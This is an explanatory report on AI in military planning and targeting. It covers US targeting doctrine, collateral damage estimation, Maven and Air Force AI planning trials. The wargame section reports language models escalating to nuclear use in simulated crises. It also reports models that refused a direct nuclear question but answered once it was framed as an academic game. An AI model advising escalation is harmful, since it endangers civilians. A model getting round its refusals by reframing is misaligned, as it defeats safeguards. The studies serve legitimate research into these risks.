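# AI in Military Planning and Targeting, and the Movement Toward Automated Lethal Decisions

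## How does a military choose and approve a target?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft plans, search surveillance data, propose targets and match weapons to them. Some weapons also carry software that completes an attack without human guidance. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang note in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024) that militaries have used computerised tools in decisions about force for decades. Older tools followed rules written by programmers, while many newer ones learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data. Militaries have used such systems in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and in the US campaign against Iran in 2026, raising the question of whether lethal decisions are passing from people to machines.

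A planned strike on a single building requires a long series of decisions by people in several different offices. The US procedure is public in some detail, chiefly through *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the targeting doctrine that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, issue to its forces. *Joint Publication 3-60* divides the work into a six-phase targeting cycle, which runs from setting aims to assessing the damage. The phases often overlap. Doctrine describes what ought to happen, but commanders in any country may depart from their own procedures in war, and those procedures differ between countries.

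### Putting a missile store on the list

In a hypothetical case, analysts suspect that a warehouse at the edge of a town holds ballistic missiles. A school stands 150 metres away.

The targeting cycle begins when the joint force commander, who leads the army, navy and air units in an operation, sets its aims within guidance from the president and the defence secretary. One aim might be to stop missile attacks on a port. Intelligence analysts then study the enemy's missile force as a system of launchers, resupply vehicles, fuel stores, command links and connecting roads. They ask how much each part matters and how easily the enemy could replace it or do without it. The only warehouse supplying the region's launchers is a better target than one of twenty. But if the enemy can empty it overnight, it may no longer be worth striking by the time an aircraft arrives.

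Suppose satellite images show trucks of the right length backing up to the warehouse. An analyst proposes the warehouse for further work and opens an electronic folder for imagery, coordinates and legal notes. After more research, the warehouse goes on a list of candidate targets. If it might be something else, or might also serve civilians, the commander can ask the national intelligence agencies for a second opinion. This vetting is optional because the agencies could not do it for every target, and the commander can proceed despite their doubts. A validation board then checks the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders governing when forces may fight. Once the board validates the warehouse, the head of the air, land or naval force can propose it for attack in a particular period.

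The word "nomination" covers both the analyst's early proposal and this later request for a strike, so a claim that software "nominates targets" could mean either that the software suggests buildings worth studying or that it suggests buildings to bomb.

Staff also keep a no-strike list of places such as hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites. Germany entered a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), because a site may be listed for policy reasons alone, so attacking a listed site is not always unlawful. The list can also miss protected buildings, so analysts must search current imagery for them.

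They must also establish positive identification, meaning evidence that the object is what they take it to be. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction on forecasting civilian harm, requires this while analysts develop the target and again before the attack, and the process stops without it. A footnote cites operational feedback indicating that most incidents of unintended harm result from misidentified targets, an error that accurate blast calculations do not correct.

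### Estimating civilian harm and matching a weapon

Specialists called weaponeers work out which munition, and how many, would destroy the store. Alongside them, trained analysts forecast the unintended harm to civilians and their property, a step called collateral damage estimation. The 2015 instruction sets out five levels of this analysis. Its successor, which is classified according to the trade publication Defense Daily, may differ in detail.

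At the early levels the analyst draws a hazard area around the target and looks for civilians or protected buildings inside it. The radius combines the reach of the weapon's effects with the likely error in delivering it. That error has two sources: the weapon may land away from its aimpoint, and the coordinates may be slightly wrong. Analysts express each as the radius that contains 90 per cent of cases, then take the square root of the sum of the squares:

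total error = √(delivery error² + location error²)

With a delivery error of 6 metres and a location error of 8, the total is 10 metres.

The real hazard radii are in restricted tables, so the radii here are invented. Level 1 applies one radius large enough for almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory, say 1,000 metres. The school lies inside it, so the result is "high" and the analyst moves on to level 2, which assumes a precision-guided weapon and a radius of 400 metres. The school is still inside. At level 3 the analyst picks a particular warhead, with a delayed fuze so that it bursts underground or inside the building. The radius shrinks to 120 metres, the school falls outside it, and the result is "low". Aircrews may then attack with that warhead or one with a smaller radius, fuzed the same way. At this level, "low" means that a person standing unprotected in the open outside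 the hazard area should face less than a 10 per cent chance of serious wounds.

If the school had been closer, the analysis would have gone further. At Level 4, analysts assume that civilians are indoors and limit the expected blast damage to their buildings. At Level 5, they estimate the number of casualties, using population density and whatever they know about when people are present. Under the 2015 text, an estimate above a set cut-off made the target "sensitive" and sent it to more senior officials for review, who can include the defence secretary or the president. The Pentagon, the US defence department, removed that cut-off from its doctrine in 2018, Defense Daily reported. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told the publication that such a number forces commanders to discuss how much civilian harm they will accept. The Pentagon says its estimation process is rigorous and routinely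 updated.

The method is weakest for a target such as a missile store. Analysts leave secondary explosions out of the estimate because they cannot predict them consistently, and such explosions would matter most in a building full of missiles. They also leave out malfunctioning weapons and any passing cars or pedestrians they cannot foresee. The imagery may be 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution commanders against treating the results as "ground truth", and a "low" estimate for this warehouse could be badly wrong.

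### Approval, strike and assessment

By this point the warehouse is one entry in a draft list that staff have ranked by priority. A cut line marks roughly where the available aircraft and weapons run out. Military lawyers, called staff judge advocates in the US forces, review the choice of targets and the forces assigned to each target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want a lawyer available at every level of command to advise the commander, who makes the decision.

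The commander, or a deputy with delegated authority, then approves, amends or rejects the list. The commander normally gets a briefing that summarises the plan and the reasons for it. The procedure does not require the commander to read each folder, so "the commander approved the target" may mean that the commander approved a list that included it.

Once the units receive their orders, their planners work out the details of the mission and check that the target's location is accurate and that a strike still serves the aim. If it becomes clear that the warehouse is no longer a lawful target, they must cancel or suspend the attack. Afterwards, analysts assess whether the weapon hit, whether the warehouse still functions, what harm civilians suffered, and whether to recommend another strike.

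All of this describes deliberate targeting, which can begin in peacetime. US regional commands keep databases of potential targets for possible future wars. Dynamic targeting covers targets that turn up during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. If a launcher drives out of the warehouse, crews and headquarters staff have to find it, fix its position and identity, track it, choose and approve a way of attacking it, engage it and assess the result. The legal standards stay the same, but there may be much less information about the target. A forward observer or an aircrew can make the harm estimate by voice, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call a "degraded mode" that carries more risk. A single aircraft with sensors and weapons can carry out almost the whole sequence with much less outside coordination.

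### The commander's three legal duties

The duty of *distinction* is to direct attacks only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warehouse full of missiles clearly qualifies, but it may not once the enemy has emptied and abandoned it. A school can lose its protection and become a lawful target if the enemy uses it to store weapons. So can a hospital that the enemy misuses, but only after the enemy has ignored a warning.

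*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the commander anticipates. Collateral damage estimation helps predict the harm, but the value of destroying the store is a judgement that cannot be looked up in a table. Three expected deaths might be acceptable if the missiles are about to be fired at a city, and excessive if the store holds obsolete parts. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out deciding proportionality by a numerical process alone.

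Commanders must also take feasible *precautions*. They have to verify the target, look for weapons and methods that would do less harm, warn civilians unless the attack depends on surprise, and call the attack off if the facts change. This duty is separate from proportionality. A daytime strike on the warehouse might pass the proportionality test but still breach the duty to take precautions if nobody considered a night strike that would have worked as well with the school empty.

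### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives a person information, rankings or recommendations, but does not itself apply force. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled targeting and command software, is one example. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. Much the same image-recognition program could be used in either system, supporting a decision when it marks a vehicle as a launcher on an analyst's screen, or forming part of an autonomous weapon when it is installed in a drone that attacks whatever the program marks.

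*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that objections to one kind of system may not apply to another. It separates software that processes intelligence or recommends targets from software that guides a weapon at the end of its flight, controls it through a whole engagement or coordinates a swarm. A drone that loses its radio link and keeps following the target its operator chose raises different problems from a program that ranks a thousand buildings as possible targets.

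In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff noted that computers already handled many parts of the targeting process, though no single tool covered all of it, and urged commanders to automate more where possible. They also warned against relying on automation for expertise. In one of their examples, weather data passes straight from machine to machine, and a commander might weigh the risks of a strike using information that has expired. Nadibaidze and colleagues distrust the word "support" in "decision support", since it presumes that the software strengthens human judgement when it may weaken it. Dorsey and Bo's *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025) draws on reports of Israeli practice since October 2023 to argue that such systems increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can displace people from decisions that carry legal weight.

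### What "a human decides" can mean

People who debate autonomy usually sort systems by the human's place in the "loop". With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack, so a drone sends back a picture of the launcher and waits. With a human *on* the loop, the drone attacks unless the person watching it intervenes. With a human *out* of the loop, a person chooses the search area and switches the drone on but plays no further part, and the drone searches the area and strikes whatever matches its programming.

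These labels describe only the final attack, so they are of little use for understanding decision-support systems. Suppose a program had picked out the warehouse from satellite images, and after the strike a spokesperson said that a human made the decision. That would be true of the general who made missile stores a priority but never heard of this one, the analyst who accepted the program's label, the commander who approved the list, and the pilot who bombed a set of coordinates and could not see inside the building. Yet perhaps only the analyst considered whether the building contained missiles, and that judgement most needs checking if most unintended harm begins with misidentification.

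A person at the right step in the process may still judge poorly. They may rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, which is called automation bias, or reject the advice even when it is as good as or better than the alternative, which is called algorithm aversion.

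## What does AI do in military planning today?

Much of the work behind the warehouse strike was clerical: gathering imagery, updating folders, ranking lists and typing orders. Armed forces have brought AI into planning mainly through jobs like these. Some of the software is already fielded, meaning that headquarters use it in real operations. Other tools are still on trial, and some exist only as announcements or proposals.

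### From intelligence summaries to ammunition supply

Militaries already use AI to combine intelligence from many sources, and this is its best-established use. Wood and colleagues give the example of MetaConstellation, a platform from the US software company Palantir, which also built Maven. It takes in data from satellites, radars, acoustic sensors, ship-tracking systems and social media. Image-recognition models identify vehicles and buildings and flag changes, while language-processing models search text for clues about who is where and what they intend. Users can type questions in ordinary English and set rules that trigger an alert, such as when trucks gather at a warehouse. Much of this comes from Palantir's own description, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without scrutiny.

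Maven has spread quickly through the US forces. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for a Georgetown University research centre, traces this spread to an experiment by the army's XVIII Airborne Corps in August 2020, which did not go especially well. By 2022 the corps relied on Maven for targeting, and 20 people did work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Because the two headcounts are nearly two decades apart, comparing them can't show how much of the reduction was due to AI. By 2025 Maven had 20,000 active users, according to the head of the US agency for satellite imagery and mapping. By early 2026 every US combatant command, the top level of operational headquarters, had licences for it.

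Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, arrived on military networks more recently. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) points to GenAI.mil, a platform that the Pentagon announced in December 2025. By spring 2026 Maven also contained Claude, Anthropic's language model, according to *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026), a paper for the think tank cep. It is hard to tell from access alone how the military uses these models, since the same model could shorten a weather report or draft a strike plan.

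Drafting orders is harder to classify. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say one function of a decision-support system is to create a correctly formatted target assignment or execution order and send it to the right unit. This is closer to filling in a form than to composing a plan. There is little public evidence that language models write whole operation orders in real campaigns.

The most detailed ideas for using AI in logistics are still proposals. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that artillery units finding targets faster will run out of ammunition faster. They propose a tool to forecast which units will run short and suggest how to resupply them. They propose another for the daily plan that assigns aircraft to missions, because preparing each plan takes 72 hours. Neither tool exists, though parts of them may be in development. The main obstacle is getting the data, much of which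 individual units keep in PowerPoint slides and spreadsheets of their own design.

Militaries are testing AI that generates and compares courses of action, most visibly in the US Air Force. Publicly known wargaming with language models is mostly academic research.

### What governments have ordered

The Pentagon wants to adopt AI faster. As part of the push for an "AI-first" force, defence secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 gave the department's digital and AI office the task and the authority to get data like those spreadsheets released.

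In June President Trump extended the push to all the national security agencies with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It directs them to make the most advanced commercial models broadly available to their staff "without delay". It gave them 120 days to revise their purchasing rules to allow models from several vendors, and to submit common methods for testing AI. The memorandum also calls for a test range for national security uses, if Congress funds it. Contracts must ensure that no company can disable or alter a system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude.

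NSPM-11 replaces a Biden administration memorandum. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that it also revokes some of that administration's restrictions. EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new text "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and keeps commanders accountable for lawful use, but its public text doesn't say which planning decisions a person must make. It consists largely of instructions with deadlines, so it is better evidence of what the administration wants than of what any headquarters now does.

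Ukraine's Delta is the clearest example of a fielded system outside the United States. Küsters and Conradie describe it as a command platform for identifying and engaging targets on the ground and in the air. In March 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, confirmed that Delta's targeting models were being trained on real battlefield data, and announced an AI defence centre with British support. This is evidence that Delta uses AI to find targets, but it doesn't show whether Delta also drafts plans.

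NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version of Maven for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters responsible for its missions. British and Canadian personnel have also taken part in the US Air Force trials. The public record on China and Russia is much thinner. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention Chinese experiments with decision-support systems for strategy and tactics. Küsters and Conradie, citing research from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, report that Russia's forces depend on foreign civilian models whose weights anyone can download. It is unclear how far either country's staffs rely on such tools for operational planning.

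### How a language model drafts a course of action

Suppose a launcher has left the warehouse, and the commander wants to stop it before it can fire on the port. The staff need several courses of action to compare.

Users first give the software the commander's intent, which is a broad statement of what the operation should achieve, along with the positions of friendly units and tables showing what each weapon can do. A language model then writes a fragment at a time, basing each one on this material and the text so far. This process doesn't guarantee that what it writes is true, so the model could produce a fluent plan that relies on an aircraft that doesn't exist. Developers reduce the risk of such inventions, known as hallucinations, by telling the model to work from a dataset that people have already checked.

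The software can then work in three steps, as in one Air Force experiment described in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026). It first lists possible actions against the launcher, such as destroying it or jamming its communications. For each action, it ranks the best-suited units and weapons. It then builds a fuller plan around each match by adding whatever else the mission needs, perhaps a refuelling aircraft and something to suppress the enemy's air defences.

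A well-designed tool leaves the arithmetic to ordinary code. If one missile has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the launcher, and each shot is independent of the other, the chance that at least one of two missiles succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.7)² = 0.91

or 91 per cent. The formula breaks down when the misses share a cause. Two missiles aimed at the same wrong coordinates will both miss, and the plan will still show 91 per cent.

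A staff officer must now check that the draft's positions and ranges match the source documents, that the aircraft are available and have enough fuel, and that the three options differ in more than take-off time. Some options will also depend on capabilities that someone else controls. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force experiments, told Henley that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber attack, but must still prepare those options for a commander who does. The officer corrects the draft, removes weak options and adds any that the software missed before the commander chooses.

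Starting from a draft saves time, but it can narrow what the officer thinks about. Wood and colleagues list framing effects, in which the way a choice is presented changes the decision, among the risks of decision-support systems. An officer shown four ways to strike the launcher may not ask whether it would be better to follow it and find the others.

### How many machine-made plans are usable?

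The best public evidence comes from a series of US Air Force experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Military personnel worked beside software developers, who had about two weeks to build and adjust the tools. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* dates the first round to April 2025. The Air Force said AI made planning seven times faster in that round and made no more mistakes than people did.

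The second round, in July 2025, covered matching weapons to targets. Six company teams and one military team took part. Human staff produced three options in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But some of the AI's options would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude said the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

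The Pentagon's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* gives a more favourable account, describing the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". It reports that in one case 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. Both accounts could be right, because software that matches human accuracy but generates far more solutions also generates far more flawed ones. Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 per cent of those were valid, each problem would come with about 90 flawed solutions, whose flaws would take expertise to spot.

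The third round, in September 2025, tested full courses of action. Participants from the US, Canada and Britain had an hour to solve problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base, or protecting a disabled ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own report, says that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and that the AI tools were up to 90 per cent faster. Of the courses of action people produced, 48 per cent were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 97 per cent for the best AI tool.

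The 97 per cent figure is for one of the seven tools. Henley gives no scores for the other six and does not say how many plans either percentage is based on. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions", which she found useful as a starting point.

Ohlund gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken people outside their usual training and put them under stress. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines got the same 20 or so pages of background, which the people tended to forget under pressure. The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form its software could process, work that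 a headquarters at war may not have anyone free to do.

The simulation also couldn't fully model weather, so people announced events such as airfield closures themselves. The subtle mistakes in the previous round reportedly involved sensors and weather, and this test may have given the tools fewer chances to make them. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, but he considered none of the tools ready for operational use. The Air Force lists generating courses of action as one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out.

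In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of AI tools to cover planning from listing possible actions to building the full plan. Captain Adam Sochia said that one tasking used to take his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the software they could finish five or six in that time. Analysis of the data was still under way when Ohlund spoke to DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, so there was no new figure for how many plans were sound. A later round added rules of engagement that changed during the exercise. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* also reports faster work but gives no accuracy figures.

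These experiments are good evidence that software can give a trained crew more options in less time. The evidence that those options are better than a staff's own comes mainly from one tool, which was given carefully prepared data and compared with people working on unfamiliar problems.

### Language models in simulated crises

A workable plan can still make a war worse. Researchers have studied this danger by putting language models in charge of countries in simulated crises.

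In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran wargames among invented nations and found that all five AI models they tested tended to escalate. The escalation was sudden and unpredictable, and in rare cases it ended in nuclear use. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted the models' answers.

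The worry remains with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation in writing and predicted its opponent's next move. It then issued a public signal and chose a private action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at once. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described to the models in words, without numbers. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one and notified only the side whose action it had replaced.

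The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages come from small samples. Each model led a country 14 times, counting both sides of the games it played against itself, so 7 per cent is a single case. The figures also include accidents. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened because the accident rule made an already extreme choice worse, so Gemini's was the only deliberate one. Some of the tactical strikes may also have been accidents, since 86 per cent of games had at least one.

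Eight options offered some form of concession, from a minimal one up to surrender, and no model ever picked one, so accidents don't explain the lack of concessions. Deadlines seemed to matter as well. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit, although Payne cautions that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios. Payne's results also partly reflect how language models play a game that somebody has to win, and the scenarios gave them reasons to fight. Some included a warning that a country that backed down could lose its allies, and the profile of one of the two leaders included a taste for risk.

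Jensen and colleagues used a very different design and found a very different rate of nuclear use. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team varied which country was deciding and how the prompt described the stakes. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. Threats were more common, and threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

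The same model often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent the runs included both a nuclear and a non-nuclear choice. The models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and the models' explanations sometimes referred to them.

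Even the language of the prompt can change what a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models an identical history of nine rounds in a contest over an invented resource, "oranium", and asked for a move in the tenth. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, so it could launch without risking retaliation. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use, but all nine took part when the question was framed as a move in an academic game. A refusal in a chat window is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave inside planning software that words the question differently.

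None of these experiments gave a model's advice to a working staff and measured what the staff then decided, so it is unclear how far the results apply to a real headquarters. A real staff can reject an option, ask for more intelligence or telephone an ally, but the experiments' fixed menus mostly left out such moves. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of arms-control questions with "None of the above" added, 14 of the 24 answers were "None of the above", and all 14 proposed cooperating under conditions. Military software also comes with its own instructions, documents and tools, which could make the same model more or less cautious. The experiments also tested particular versions of models, which companies replace every few months.

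The inconsistency applies more readily to real planning. If two officers put the same question to the same model and only one gets a list of options that includes a nuclear threat, the commanders they brief start with different options. A staff would be unlikely to notice unless it routinely asked several times. A low average rate of extreme advice is also less reassuring than it looks, because a commander in a crisis might see only one of the answers.

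### Promises about nuclear weapons

The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have all said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues, who cite the Arms Control Association. The other two nuclear-armed states are Israel and North Korea.

The promises concern the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep them and still have a language model summarise the warning reports and draft the options its leader sees. The public text of NSPM-11 doesn't mention nuclear weapons, though it provides for a classified annex on sensitive matters.

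## How does AI produce a target recommendation, and how often is it right?

Software proposes targets in two main ways. It searches images for objects such as tanks and missile launchers, as Maven does, or it searches records about people and scores how closely each person resembles a known fighter. Much more is public about the image search, but there are few figures on how often it is right.

### How Project Maven became a permanent programme

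The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives a similar example from Maxar, a commercial satellite company. Maxar's technology chief said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

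*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that US forces had Maven's image-recognition models in Iraq, Syria and Somalia by December 2017. It draws on the journalist Katrina Manson's book about the project, the source of much of what is publicly known about it. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor.

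The name Maven now covers two connected systems. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles satellite imagery and mapping, runs the models that recognise objects in images. Palantir's platform, the Maven Smart System, puts those detections on a map with other intelligence. Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025) lists social media posts and readiness reports from friendly units among the platform's other inputs.

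Palantir's first contract for the Maven Smart System, in May 2024, was worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. On 9 March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it its own line in the defence budget. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reports that his memo also moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's digital and AI office. The Pentagon renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Newsroom America. Feinberg set a deadline of the end of September. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), published eight days before the deadline, still described the change as an instruction.

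Use of the platform grew before the paperwork was complete. A senior Pentagon official told Harper's audience in September that it had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that from 1 October the Marine Corps told its units to give an account to everyone authorised to have one. NATO (2026) says its version reached full technical operational capability in June.

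### From an image to the approval queue

Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher parked beside the warehouse. People have already drawn boxes around launchers, tanks and lorries in many thousands of other images and labelled each box. Engineers have trained a model on these examples, adjusting it until its boxes and labels match the human ones. The model then draws boxes on the new photograph and gives each one a label and a confidence score, such as "launcher, 0.87".

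An 87 per cent score for a launcher measures how strongly the image matches what the model learned about launchers. A user can read it as an 87 per cent chance only if someone has checked that about 87 of every 100 detections with that score are launchers. Engineers call this calibration. A model calibrated for the desert may not be well calibrated for snow.

Someone also has to choose a cut-off below which detections aren't shown. Those above it appear in yellow boxes on the user's screen, and analysts are supposed to check them.

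The platform then brings in other information about the same place, a step known as fusion. At US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, the platform drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, which takes the figure from Manson. Agreement between sources is strong evidence if they are independent. For example, if there are 10 launchers and 90 lorries near the warehouse, a model that marks 90 per cent of the launchers and 10 per cent of the lorries will mark nine of each. A marked vehicle then has a one in two chance of being a launcher. If radio intercepts have the same error rates, and their errors are independent of the model's, both sources will mark about eight of the launchers and one of the lorries. A vehicle marked by both therefore has a nine in ten chance of being a launcher.

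If the second source is an analyst's report based on the same photograph, it adds almost no information, and the chance stays near one in two. On a screen, both cases can look like agreement between two sources.

Once an analyst accepts the launcher, it can be nominated as a target. In public demonstrations of the Maven Smart System, a user selects a detected target and compares the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The software ranks them using factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The ranking can affect civilians. A ranking that favours speed would put an aircraft eight minutes away with a large bomb above one 25 minutes away with a smaller bomb, although the smaller bomb might spare the school.

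The request then goes to whoever has authority to approve it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes software that passes the request digitally from analysts to decision-makers to firing units, and then to the analysts who assess the damage. The older procedure involved the same people, but they worked across several systems. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's digital and AI chief, said in March 2026 that staff had been moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

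Putting everything on one platform makes it easier to turn an analytical tool into one that runs operations. A former senior defence official, quoted anonymously by DefenseScoop, called these "two fundamentally different things". The official said it would be "a big deal" if forces began targeting from the platform, which until now had generated targets and passed them to people for review.

### What a language model adds

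Image models produce a long list of objects, places and times. A language model lets a user ask questions about that list, such as which launchers have moved since yesterday. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at NGA, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends.

Models such as Claude also scan and summarise relevant documents for the Maven Smart System, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). This could help an analyst find a forgotten report about the warehouse, but a summary of ten reports could also omit the one line saying that the tenant had moved out. The analyst would have to open the originals to notice the omission.

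The claims about speed are hard to check. An unnamed NGA official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. GZERO Media (2026) gives Manson's figures as around 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. Both accounts rely on Manson's reporting, so they do not confirm each other. The daily figures count how many targets the system can process, not how many were correct or attacked. GZERO Media reports that Manson is concerned that, at this pace, people are losing the ability to cross-check what they approve.

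### How accurate are the detections?

The best-known accuracy figures are now old. In Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts from the army's XVIII Airborne Corps. In bad conditions, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. Its training images came disproportionately from deserts, and it did worse in other landscapes.

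Developers have since replaced or retrained the models, so 60 per cent is not a reliable measure of Maven's accuracy today. The 2024 figure also left out false alarms. Software that finds 60 of 100 tanks is useful if it marks nothing else, but if it also marks 500 tractors, it could be dangerous, or so annoying that analysts stop looking.

The result also depends on how people and software divide the work. Suppose the two percentages are shares of real tanks found, and that the tanks analysts miss have nothing to do with the ones the software misses. If both search every image, together they miss only

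0.40 × 0.16 = 0.064

or about 6 per cent of the tanks. But if there are too many images and analysts look only at what the software has marked, a tank has to get past both of them to make the list. The share found is then

0.60 × 0.84 = 0.504

or about half. In practice the misses would overlap, since camouflage that fools the software may fool the analyst as well. Maven exists because people cannot search everything, so the second arrangement is closer to how it works for much of the imagery.

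More recent official statements are vaguer. AFCEA reported that in 2024 General Cogbill of the XVIII Airborne Corps gave the system a "C" and said the corps would welcome anything better. Staff stood over analysts to check their work as the software labelled a tank, and the corps tested the system every 90 days. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among Maven's achievements better models that "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects, but it gives no percentage and doesn't describe the test. CSIS also describes dramatic improvement without giving an error rate.

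The models have very likely improved a great deal since 2024, but it is much less clear how well they now work in snow or smoke, or against an enemy using decoys. Probasco recounts that soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. That is a good way to fix software, but it depends on someone noticing the decline. NGA has since started a pilot scheme to accredit image-recognition models. Bloomberg (2026) reported that Feinberg's memo also said permanent status would allow rigorous testing standards for the Maven Smart System, which suggests that the Pentagon still saw room for stricter standards in March 2026.

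Even a very accurate model makes many mistakes across millions of detections. NGA's director spoke in 2025 of sifting through that many a day (MeriTalk, 2025). If 99 per cent of one million detections were correct, 10,000 would still be wrong. Most of those errors would not matter to anyone planning a strike, but analysts would have to find the few that did.

### What the XVIII Airborne Corps comparison measured

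Probasco reports that the corps's targeting cell, with 20 staff, matched the performance of the 2,000-person "time-critical" cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Such cells deal with targets that may soon move or disappear. People often cite the comparison as evidence that AI targeting works well, which is a broader claim than Probasco's.

The corps did this in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and progressed to live fire at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed participants and watched a development exercise in June 2023. The comparison is about efficiency, or how much targeting work a cell of a given size can do. Probasco gives no error rate for either cell and no estimate of civilian harm, which an exercise on a firing range could hardly provide. NGA's director later said the small team had matched and even exceeded the 2003 cell, but Breaking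 Defense's account of the speech contains no measurements either.

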